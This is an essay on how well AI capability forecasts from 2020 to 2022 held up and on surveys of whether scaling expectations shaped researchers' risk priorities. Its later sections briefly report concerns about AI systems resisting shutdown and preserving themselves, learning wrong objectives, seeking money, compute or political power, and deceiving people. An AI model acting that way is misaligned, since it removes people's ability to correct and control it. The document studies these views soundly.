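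| Benchmark | What a system has to do | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve problems from school mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognise objects in pictures altered to mislead it | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

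In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) found that the MATH and MMLU results were both in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and even that forecast had surprised Steinhardt at the time because it seemed too optimistic.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had been careless. Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution could be, which may have made some of them look more confident than they were. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a better interface would have put the MMLU result inside his range, but he did not think it would have done the same for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score on a site without such limits. The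 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

Steinhardt concluded that progress really had been surprising, and that the median machine-learning researcher would probably have done even worse than the forecasters. He admitted that no researchers had registered predictions that could prove this. He had found the forecasts too bold himself, even though he was usually bolder than his colleagues. He also noted that at least one person had called MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. This evidence is suggestive, but it relies on his impression of other people's views. He invited researchers who disagreed to register forecasts for the following year.

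When Steinhardt's group published the MATH benchmark in 2021, it noted that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale. The record MATH score came from Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on scientific and mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its working and got 33.6% with one attempt per problem, and 50.3% when Google had it attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer. So the group was right that size alone would not be enough, but the extra methods were simple and arrived within 18 months. Google happened to publish the result on the day the forecasts were due to be scored.

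One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested that scores on a new benchmark can jump once people try to do well on it, and few had yet tried with MATH. On the LAMBADA test, the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. A sensible forecaster who knew this would have given a wider range of possible scores, whatever their views on scaling.

Forecasters took time to overcome the problem. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the next MATH result fell within Hypermind's forecast range, but the MMLU result was again far outside it. Steinhardt and the forecasting site Metaculus both did better on MMLU. By 2025, forecasters had become quite good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple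 computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters were about 20 percentage points too low.

By contrast, systems improved more slowly than forecasters expected on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether they can recognise objects in pictures altered to fool them. Forecasters thus underestimated ability and slightly overestimated robustness, and a lack of robustness is close to what Marcus and Davis had complained about all along.

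### Branwen's forecasts of May 2022

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), written on the second anniversary of GPT-3, Branwen predicted what would happen over the next two years. He later added his own verdicts in brackets. He gave no probabilities and may have graded himself generously, but he was frank about his biggest mistake. He had expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give ordinary users direct access to powerful models. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its rivals hurried to follow. Branwen called this his "most important wrong prediction", and excused it partly by saying that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular a slightly improved model with a convenient website would be.

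Several of his technical forecasts held up. He thought models would learn to generate video next, and that someone would eventually build one for music. He suggested that automated mathematics might be close to a sudden improvement, a month before the MATH record. He also expected PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, to remain the largest model that uses all its parameters for every token. Meta's largest model of 2024 had 405 billion.

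His predictions about robustness and learning did less well. He had thought that scale alone would solve the problem of misleading pictures for the largest vision models. In 2025 he noted that nobody had shown this and that researchers had largely dropped the question. He had also expected "continual learning", in which a model keeps learning after its release, to happen naturally. He later judged that research strongly supports the idea but that nobody uses it in practice. Steven Byrnes and Sutton both regard the lack of continual learning as a basic flaw of language models, so the gap is more important than he makes it sound.

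Branwen made a clear forecast of "no major progress in self-driving cars" because he expected companies like Waymo to remain too cautious, but he gave no verdict on it. By the spring of 2024, Waymo was selling driverless rides in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. This was a rare case of a believer in scaling being too pessimistic about AI, and his reasoning was about organisations and safety standards rather than models.

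### Kokotajlo's scenario

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022 that seemed plausible to him, then assumed it had happened and wrote one for 2023, and so on to 2026. He expected reality to depart from the story quickly, and challenged anyone who held that against him to produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021.

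*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) broke the first three years into 35 claims and graded each.

| Year of the story | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

A bit more than half of the predictions were simply right, and accuracy fell for later years. The grader was especially impressed that Kokotajlo had predicted that by 2023 revenue would cover training costs within about a year. Kokotajlo's estimate of around 5 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest training run of 2024 was also close. The grader spent only about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition. The assessment was not fully independent, because some scores changed after comments from Lifland, who was by then collaborating with Kokotajlo.

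Kokotajlo predicted that by 2025 making models bigger would no longer be "what's cool". Developers would instead let them run for longer before answering, and combine them in what he called bureaucracies, in which some model processes call on others or check their work. He predicted that AI assistants would finally be useful for serious work in 2026. Collier went through the story with him for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) and found both predictions strikingly accurate. He told her he had asked what the obvious next step was at each stage, and had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

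Kokotajlo was wrong about how developers would train those assistants. He had imagined them training language models on games, above all the negotiation game Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research instead. He had also imagined that expert-level Diplomacy play would come in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that AI beat people at the game in late 2022, three years earlier than he predicted. He had expected assistants to play video games with their users too, and says he should have worked out how much it costs to process the images.

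His largest error was about propaganda. In his story, political movements and governments use language models to shape opinion, until by 2026 the internet has split into territories, each with its own censorship. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", though he is unsure how much influence happens out of sight. He also expected new factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage got worse. Sceptics of language models shared the worry about propaganda, which the parrots paper listed as a danger, so the mistake was not limited to one side.

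Kokotajlo wrote that in 2024 there would be nothing "substantially bigger" than the models of the year before. Whether he was right depends on how the grader reads "substantially". The 2025 evaluation lists the prediction among his most impressive, while Collier counts it against him because developers did train some bigger models that year.

### Why forecasts of model size were too high

Kokotajlo wrote that by 2025 the largest models would have trillions of parameters. He told Collier that he had looked at work such as Cotra's and extended the recent growth in size. His prediction is hard to score because developers now rarely publish the size of their best models. But many forecasters in 2020 and 2021 expected sizes to grow faster than they did, partly because of the scaling laws of the time.

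His own figure for the largest training run of 2024 was about 160 times the computation of GPT-3. Under the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the best model size grows as computation to the power 0.73:

175 billion × 160^0.73 ≈ 7 trillion parameters

By the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, and at six operations per parameter per token, a model with N parameters needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations, so

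N = √(5 × 10²⁵ / 120) ≈ 650 billion parameters

In the Chinchilla paper, DeepMind reported a better way to use a training budget, one that gives a model about a tenth of the size for the same money. A forecaster could therefore be right about spending and wrong about size. Branwen, writing after the paper came out, gave it as his reason for expecting parameter counts to stop growing.

### The predictions side by side

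| Predictor | Date | Claim | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | 2020 | No pure language model can complete "Three plus five equals" | Wrong almost at once | Bender and Koller |
| Marcus and Davis | Aug 2020 | More data will not make models like GPT-3 trustworthy | Right for the next versions, but with no date or measure | MIT Technology Review |
| Marcus | June 2022 | A day with GPT-4 will be enough to find many failures of reasoning | Very probably right, but hard to lose | Marcus |
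| Hypermind | Aug–Sept 2021 | MATH at 12.7% by June 2022 | Far too low (50.3%) | Steinhardt |
| Hypermind | Aug–Sept 2021 | MMLU at 57.1% by June 2022 | Too low (68%) | Steinhardt |
| Hypermind | Aug–Sept 2021 | Adversarial CIFAR-10 at 70.4% by June 2022 | Slightly too high | Steinhardt |
| Kokotajlo | Aug 2021 | Largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Close | *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* |
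| Kokotajlo | Aug 2021 | New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Wrong | Collier |
| Kokotajlo | Aug 2021 | In 2025 developers care more about longer running than about size | Right | Collier |
| Kokotajlo | Aug 2021 | AI propaganda helps to divide the internet by 2026 | Mostly wrong | Collier |
| Branwen | May 2022 | Large companies will not give users direct access to powerful models | Wrong within a year | *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* |
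| Branwen | May 2022 | The largest vision models will cope with misleading pictures | Not shown by 2025 | *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* |

The sceptics' prediction about trustworthiness and Branwen's prediction about misleading pictures concern nearly the same thing, and the sceptics' was more accurate. But people who extended the trends were more accurate about what models would be able to do at all than people who named a task as out of reach.

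### Selection, leaked answers and mixed causes

People remember striking failures. "You are now dead" has appeared in articles for six years, while nobody repeats the sensible answers about flour and potatoes from the same tests. People also remember forecasters' striking successes. If 200 people each write a detailed story about the future and each has a 1% chance of doing very well by luck, about two of them will seem prescient. Kokotajlo mentions that Dario Amodei and some others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by now. Less famous forecasters were also too optimistic. In *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), a LessWrong contributor gave himself a probable D for predicting that an AI-written post would get 30 votes there before the end of 2022.

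Steinhardt's contest largely avoids this problem because he chose the questions before anyone knew the answers and published the results regardless of the outcome. But it covered only four benchmarks, and the two big surprises were not independent, since better language models raised both scores.

Published prompts can also end up in the training data of later models, or a company can correct particular answers by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, raised this suspicion because GPT-3 had once invented elaborate reasons for a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets, and now gave the same sensible reply every time. Further training on human feedback could also produce that result without anyone correcting that particular answer. Alexander checked for manual corrections by trying a similar question alongside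 each of the old GPT-2 prompts, and found no sign of them. This was a good precaution, but a small-scale one. So many people have quoted the grape-juice prompt that a correct answer to it now shows almost nothing, and a tester would have to write new stories with other harmless drinks.

The hardest problem is identifying what caused the later successes. Minerva combined a very large model with special training text and repeated attempts at each problem. InstructGPT was trained with human feedback, and the assistants of 2025 and 2026 had reinforcement learning, tools and time to reason. A prediction in 2021 that AI would soon solve competition mathematics was right, but the same result doesn't prove that scaling up text prediction alone would solve it. Few forecasters on either side specified in advance which additions would count.

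### Capability in late 2026

Current systems do well on many tests of professional work. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reports scores of about 83% for GPT-5.4 on GDPval, a benchmark of knowledge work, and about 80% for Claude Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. These figures are from mid-2026, and newer models have come out since. The same generation of systems can be surprisingly weak at long tasks that children manage. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 beat the video game *Pokémon Red* for the first time in May, and took about 112,000 steps. Of the four claims that people call belief in scaling, this evidence mainly concerns the second, that models gain useful abilities as they grow. They did, across a much wider range than most forecasters expected in 2021, but other methods helped a good deal. The evidence is therefore much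 weaker for the third claim, that existing methods were already enough for general capability. Benchmark scores cannot settle whether loss will keep falling or whether scaling deserved so much of the field's money.

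## Did capability expectations decide which risks came first?

The surveys that covered both capability and risk give only limited support to the idea that expectations about scaling decided which risks researchers put first. According to this explanation, academics put bias and energy use first because they doubted scaling, while alignment researchers put catastrophe first because they believed in it. Different expectations can produce such a split even between people with the same values. By late 2026 language models could do far more than most forecasters had expected in 2021, and people who saw this coming had a reason to think early about the dangers of very capable systems.

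### How one probability can change the order

Here is an example with invented numbers. A present harm costs 10 units. If current methods yield general AI, there is a 5% chance of a loss of 10,000 units. Let p be the probability that current methods do yield general AI. Then

expected loss from general AI = p × 0.05 × 10,000 = 500p

The expected loss from general AI equals 10 units when p is 2%. Someone who puts p at 1% expects to lose 5 units to general AI and ranks the present harm first. A colleague who puts p at 20% expects to lose 100 units and ranks general AI first. They agree about how bad each loss would be and how likely general AI is to go wrong and disagree only about what current methods can do.

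If H is the present harm, q the chance of disaster given general AI, and L the size of the disaster, the order changes at

p = H / (q × L)

Other assumptions can move this threshold a long way, or remove it.

| Change to the example | Order changes at | Which danger comes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | p = 2% | Depends on p |
| The present harm recurs every year for 20 years | p = 40% | Depends on p |
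| The present harm is 1,000 units | Never | The present harm, even if p is 100% |
| The chance of disaster given general AI is 0.05% | Never | The present harm, even if p is 100% |
| Other methods have a 30% chance of yielding general AI | Never | General AI, even if p is zero |
| The disaster counts as 1,000,000 units because of its effect on future generations | p = 0.02% | General AI, for almost everyone |

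Stuart Russell's position resembles the fifth row, since he doubts scaling but expects somebody to succeed by another route.

The two people also rank the risks in the same order if their probabilities are on the same side of the threshold. Most AI researchers who answered the AAAI survey thought scaling current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI, but "unlikely" could easily mean a 10% chance. At 10%, the expected loss is 50 units, five times the present harm. A sceptic who ranks the present harm first must be almost certain that scaling will fail, or must disagree with the alignment researcher about something else.

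The largest danger is also not always the best one to work on. Suppose a year's research could either remove a tenth of the present harm, saving 1 unit, or reduce the expected loss from general AI by a thousandth, saving 0.5p units. The second saving is at most half a unit, so even someone certain that scaling would work could reasonably spend the year on the present harm.

### The 2022 survey of language researchers

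Between May and June 2022, Michael and colleagues asked NLP researchers about scaling, AGI and ethics in the same questionnaire. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 had published enough papers to qualify, about 5% of the target group. They could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement. There was no neutral option, but they could decline to take a side. The percentages below combine the two kinds of agreement and leave out people who declined.

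| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Scaling up established methods will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling | 72% |
| Private firms have too much influence on the field | 74% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% |
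| Automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |
| The carbon footprint of training large models should be a major concern | 60% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% |
| NLP research will have a positive effect on the world | 87% |

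The first statement allowed for any computing power and data that could exist this century, so the 17% who agreed were not claiming that scaling would succeed soon. It also concerned NLP problems rather than general capability, so a researcher could think that scaling would leave some language problems unsolved and still expect it to produce a dangerous system.

The statement about catastrophe is hard to interpret too, because "plausible" might mean a 1% chance to one person and a serious danger to another. Some respondents said they would have agreed if the statement had named something milder than nuclear war. Others objected to the idea that an AI system makes decisions at all, since people choose its training data and decide where to use it.

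Even so, the totals show that concern about AGI and concern about carbon were not alternatives. If 58% thought AGI should be a priority and 60% thought carbon should be a major concern, at least 18% must have thought both. (This is approximate, because slightly different people declined to answer each question.)

The sample overrepresented Americans, who made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It underrepresented researchers from Asia and the Pacific, who made up 8% of respondents but 26% of members. More than a third of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter, where people often argued about scaling.

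### Which answers went together

Michael and colleagues also measured how closely the answers to each pair of statements were related, using Spearman's correlation. This compares the order of respondents, ranked by their answers, on the two statements. It is +1 if the two orders match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and close to zero if they are unrelated.

| Pair of opinions | Correlation |
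|---|---|
| Too much focus on scale; private firms have too much influence | +0.43 |
| A text-only model could understand language; recent models are steps towards AGI | +0.42 |
| Too much focus on scale; carbon is a major concern | +0.38 |
| Private firms have too much influence; carbon is a major concern | +0.35 |
| Scaling will be enough for NLP; a text-only model could understand language | +0.30 |
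| A model with images or other senses could understand language; carbon is a major concern | −0.28 |

A correlation of 0.38 is moderate. One answer accounts for about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in how people rank on the other. It also doesn't relate a capability expectation to a risk, because someone can expect scaling to work very well and still think the field focuses on it too much. The last row comes closer to the simple explanation, since people who expected more from future models were somewhat less worried about carbon.

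Believing that scaling alone would be enough had at most a modest correlation with finding a catastrophe plausible. This pair is not among the 20 strongest correlations between different parts of the survey, the weakest of which is 0.28, so its correlation can be no stronger than about 0.28, whether positive or negative. Within the part on AGI and major risks, all the answers were positively correlated, so people who saw recent progress towards AGI were more likely to find a catastrophe plausible.

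Michael and colleagues then used principal component analysis to look for groups of opinions that tended to vary together. They named the four most important groups themselves.

| Group of opinions | Share of all variation | Answers that contributed most |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalism | 11.7% | Models could understand language; carbon is not a major concern; the field does not focus too much on scale |
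| Concern about fast progress | 5.5% | AGI is important; recent models are steps towards it; releasing easily misused systems is unethical; carbon is a major concern |
| Deep learning pessimism | 5.2% | Much research on explaining models is on the wrong track; most NLP research is dubious; a catastrophe is plausible; NLP's future effect will not be good |
| Jaded empiricism | 4.0% | Predicting people's psychological traits is not inherently unethical; most NLP research is dubious |

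"A catastrophe is plausible" appears in the third group, alongside a low opinion of the field's research. It should appear in the first group if belief in scaling were the main source of fear. The first group's views on carbon fit that explanation better, since its enthusiasts for scaling are not worried about carbon. But in the second group, people who take AGI seriously also worry about carbon.

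A general outlook on the field may explain some of this. Of the respondents who expected NLP to do good in the future, 32% found a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who did not. But the four groups of opinions together account for only about 26% of the variation, so they describe few individuals well.

None of this shows what caused anyone's opinions, since people answered only once and no experiment changed their expectations. The survey had no separate sample of alignment researchers and no question that had respondents rank the risks. Someone who called carbon a major concern and a catastrophe plausible might have put either first. The closest thing to a ranking was respondents' choice of a charity to receive $10 for each completed survey. DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, received $1,140, and the rest went to a Covid-19 fund and two funds for effective charities and cash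 transfers. None of the four specialised in catastrophic AI risk, so the donations are little guide to how respondents would have divided money between the two kinds of danger.

### Safety researchers and academics compared

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to comparing the two groups. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers, and 111 answered. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

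| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.70 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.32 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 1.17 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare that matters morally | 4.29 | 3.29 | 1.00 |
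| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 0.76 |

As the simple explanation predicts, safety researchers expected more from existing methods and were more concerned about catastrophe. But the two groups disagreed even more about whether people could turn off a badly behaved system. Field's network of the most strongly correlated beliefs includes those about whether AIs will have their own goals, whether people can turn them off and whether they will try to preserve themselves, but not the belief about existing methods. He described two broad outlooks, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent.

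This suggests that beliefs about control mattered at least as much as beliefs about scaling, but the evidence is thin. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so only seven of them seem to have answered these questions. Most came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported the survey. People who join such a fellowship have probably already decided that catastrophe is a serious danger, so we can't tell from their answers which belief came first.

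On average, the academics were close to agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, but they also leaned towards saying that people overstate it. These opinions are consistent, though the second would probably matter more when choosing what to study.

### Surveys on both questions up to late 2026

AI Impacts, a research group, has been asking researchers since 2016 when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 respondents gave this an even chance of happening by 2047, and in December 2024 they gave it an even chance by 2042. Over the same period, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power rose from 5% to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

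Fear rose as the expected dates moved closer, which fits the simple explanation. But the medians don't show whether the researchers who moved their dates closer were the same ones who became more worried. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and the sample probably underrepresented researchers at the leading companies, because AI Impacts took its names from conferences where those companies now publish less.

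The wording of the question also had a large effect. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to automate every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. A person's "capability expectation" is therefore less definite than the p in a formula, since the same person might appear to expect powerful AI soon or late depending on how the question described it.

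*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of researchers in the 2023 survey thought a good outcome from such machines was more likely than a bad one. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In the worked example, a 5% chance of disaster is enough for p to decide the order.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. In the same survey, 63.7% found it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. At least 16% must therefore have thought both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that self-improving AI might be a major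 danger that soon. Perhaps they expected the breakthrough soon, or thought that a system could be dangerous without being AGI.

Even after the progress of the past four years, more researchers in this sample thought a breakthrough would be needed than thought current methods were certainly enough. Most of them also thought the main risks came from how people would use AI. The sample is small, and the survey does not seem to have asked people to explain how their answers were related.

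In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate how severe each of 24 AI risks would be between late 2025 and late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. "Dangerous capabilities", which covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and hacking, tied with reckless competition between developers for the highest average severity. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

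The severity of a risk did not fully determine how much it concerned the experts. Only 21.6% of them included dangerous capabilities in their top three concerns, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. More chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

The list also mixes the two groups' traditional worries. Emily Bender and her co-authors had emphasised centralised power and disinformation, among other dangers. Environmental harm was one of five risks whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% even if people took practical measures against it. But the list is weak evidence about longer-term priorities, because its five-year horizon leaves out most of the period that many alignment researchers worry about. Saeri and colleagues also defined catastrophe broadly enough to include a large financial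 loss as well as mass death, and their main results do not relate each expert's ratings to their views on scaling.

(In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about both AGI dates and AI's overall impact, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains. Answers from the same people to both questions could show whether those who expect AGI earlier also expect worse effects, although they would still not show why.)

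### Bowman on understating what systems can do

Some researchers may have had the wrong value for p because they were looking at old models. Samuel Bowman gave an example in "The Dangers of Underclaiming". In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang used a simple program to add text to the examples in a reading test, which fooled many computer systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary test but only 39 on one altered version. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on that version, halving the shortfall, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as evidence about current systems.

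To see how common such delays were, Bowman looked at ten 2021 conference papers that analysed pre-trained models. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. The typical gap between a model's release and the paper about its weaknesses was nearly three years. Careful analysis takes time, so the gap wasn't necessarily anyone's fault. But a reader who combined these papers would compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones, and might underestimate how much of the progress was real.

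Bowman thought this harmed work on present dangers as well as future ones, because companies that can see a system working may ignore critics who say it doesn't work. A system can easily be useful to the company and harmful to somebody else. Software that screens job applications, for example, may save an employer time while unfairly rejecting women.

Accurate claims about capability matter for future dangers because people need time to prepare. Bowman set out four worries for readers who had not met them before:

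- The first organisations to build highly capable AI may escape public control, because they will depend less on workers and be better at persuasion.
- Developers may give a system the wrong objective, or it may learn a slightly different one from the objective they intended.
- A system with an apparently harmless objective may seek money, computing power or political power to help achieve it.
- People may not notice such problems in time, because they can't interpret large networks and have strong reasons to start using them early.

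Bowman said that none of these arguments was conclusive but that he knew of no simple refutation. The first worry is close to Bender and Gebru's concern about concentrated power, though Bowman expected that power to come partly from very capable systems. A scaling sceptic could fear the same companies because they own data and employ lobbyists.

Bowman argued that NLP researchers needed to know what the systems could do, whether or not they accepted the worries. If the worries were sound, even a small chance of a global catastrophe would justify a dramatic change of priorities. If the worries were mistaken, researchers who understood language models could show why, which would free a great deal of money for other uses and make public fear less likely to stifle useful technology.

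Contributors to the Alignment Forum mostly accepted Bowman's examples but questioned his explanation. He had suggested that researchers understated progress to counter hype. One contributor replied that academics do this in many fields, including some with no hype. A researcher with a new method wants the old ones to look bad, and a researcher writing a survey may copy an outdated description without checking. Another contributor cited a system for moral judgements, whose creators reported that it scored 91% and GPT-3 only 52%. With a better prompt and a few examples, GPT-3 scored about 84%.

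Bowman agreed that his explanation had been a little too charitable. If academics understated capability to promote their own methods, many of their statements had nothing to do with which risks they cared about.

The replies also exposed a weakness in Bowman's argument about credibility. When a contributor asked for evidence, he said that other applied sciences had probably faced similar situations but he knew of no good comparison. Employers and other users plausibly stop listening to researchers who deny what those users can see, but Bowman did not show how often this happens. The same contributor asked whether harm might grow because companies use systems more widely, even if the systems improved little. Bowman answered that researchers on fairness were already discussing this. Where wider use does increase harm, a person can reasonably put present harms first without having any opinion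 about scaling.

A reader pointed out that "short-term" might suggest he thought present harms were unimportant. He had been trying to write "present-day" throughout, and he corrected a sentence in the abstract where "short-term" remained.

### Other reasons for the same priorities

Distrust of industry is one of the explanations with the best evidence. Among academics, 82% thought that private firms had too much influence on NLP, compared with 58% of industry researchers. Someone who distrusts large companies may object to expensive models and their energy use whether or not the models work. One of Field's respondents said the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

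The published correlations allow a rough test of how much this matters. If distrust fully explained the link between concern about scale and concern about carbon, the link should disappear once distrust is held constant. The usual formula gives

(0.38 − 0.43 × 0.35) / √[(1 − 0.43²) × (1 − 0.35²)] ≈ 0.27

The correlation falls from 0.38 to about 0.27. Distrust may therefore explain part of the link, but some of the link remains. The calculation cannot show whether distrust made people oppose scaling or opposition to scaling made them distrust the companies that do it.

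People's ideas about who would be harmed may also matter. In the 2022 survey, women were less likely than men to think that a text-only model could understand language (37% vs. 58%) and more likely to think that NLP would need explicit linguistic structure. They were also more likely to call carbon a major concern (78% vs. 51%). Yet 46% of women found a catastrophe plausible, compared with 36% of all respondents, which is the opposite of what we would expect if doubts about language models made people less afraid of catastrophe.

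Among respondents from underrepresented minorities, the figure was 53%. Michael and colleagues suggest that members of these groups may trust society less to manage a dangerous technology, because existing technology already harms them disproportionately. This is a guess, and individuals differed more within each group than the groups differed from each other. But it would explain why someone might worry about both present harms and catastrophe, which beliefs about scaling don't explain well.

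The evidence on values is weaker. None of these surveys included a direct question about how much people care about future generations, or whether preventing an injustice now should take priority over reducing the chance of a larger loss later. Field's question about the welfare of AIs comes closest. Safety researchers' agreement was a full point higher than academics' on a five-point scale, although Field concluded that support was similar across groups. The groups may therefore differ in moral outlook as well as in expectations, but seven people are too few to establish this.

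Money probably affected which problems people could study. A foundation that pays for research on catastrophic risk creates jobs for people who worry about it, and researchers at a university that can't pay for large models have a reason to look for other methods. But funders also choose what to support based on their beliefs about risk. Paul Christiano argued for prosaic alignment in 2016, before language models attracted much money or attention, so later funding for work on them can't explain why he thought of it.

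Researchers' training also affects which arguments they know. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to Bowman's third worry, that systems with very different goals may all seek power. Respondents who knew the term well were a little less likely to think that others overstated catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). Jacob Steinhardt, whom Field cites, describes two habits of thought that might produce such a difference. Engineers start from problems in existing systems, while people with a more philosophical approach imagine very advanced systems and work backwards.

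Unfamiliarity with the arguments may not explain the disagreement, because people who already worry about catastrophe are also more likely to learn the vocabulary. In a small experiment, Field randomly gave participants one of four texts, including an excerpt from Russell and an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not clearly enough to show that the readings had any effect. A short excerpt is a weak test of what a course or a year of conversations might do, but the result gives little support to the idea that explaining the arguments to academics would resolve the disagreement.

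### People who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, are the best-known examples supporting the simple explanation. Hinton said in 2023 that he no longer thought AI more intelligent than people was decades away. He left Google that year to speak freely about the danger. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In the same article, Bengio says that he and others used to think AI was decades or even centuries away, and that it may now be only a few years away.

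Neither man had changed fields, and both already knew a great deal about neural networks, so their new expectations about timing are a natural explanation for their new priorities. But they changed their minds while many other people were doing the same, and they probably heard the arguments about control more often than before. Bengio worries most about systems that act on their own instead of only answering questions. That worry rests on a belief about what kind of system companies will build, and a person could expect very capable AI soon without sharing that belief.

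Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with them and has similar training and a similar place in the history of AI, but Field reports that he considers the chance of catastrophe effectively zero. His doubt that language models will lead to human-level AI may partly explain the difference. Yet he has spent years trying to build human-level AI by another method. If he succeeded and still did not expect a catastrophe, his confidence would have to come from his belief that people can control it.

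Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his expectations without changing his priorities. GPT-3 gave him some evidence that a simple design could go further than he had thought, but he had feared catastrophe long before that and still did afterward. In the worked example, his p was already far above the threshold, so raising it made the danger more urgent without changing its rank among the risks.

By 2022 Gary Marcus accepted that GPT-3 had improved, but he kept warning about unreliable systems. He thought that even with a lower error rate, people would trust answers that were sometimes wrong. He had not accepted that scaling would lead to general intelligence, so his case shows only that a researcher can acknowledge progress without adopting a new priority.

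People who agree about how capable and dangerous AI will be can still disagree about what to do. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. International Business Times quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic did understand the stakes but were locked in a race to build the technology first. If he is right about Anthropic, its staff expected very capable AI and took the danger seriously, but kept building it because they expected somebody else to do so if they stopped.
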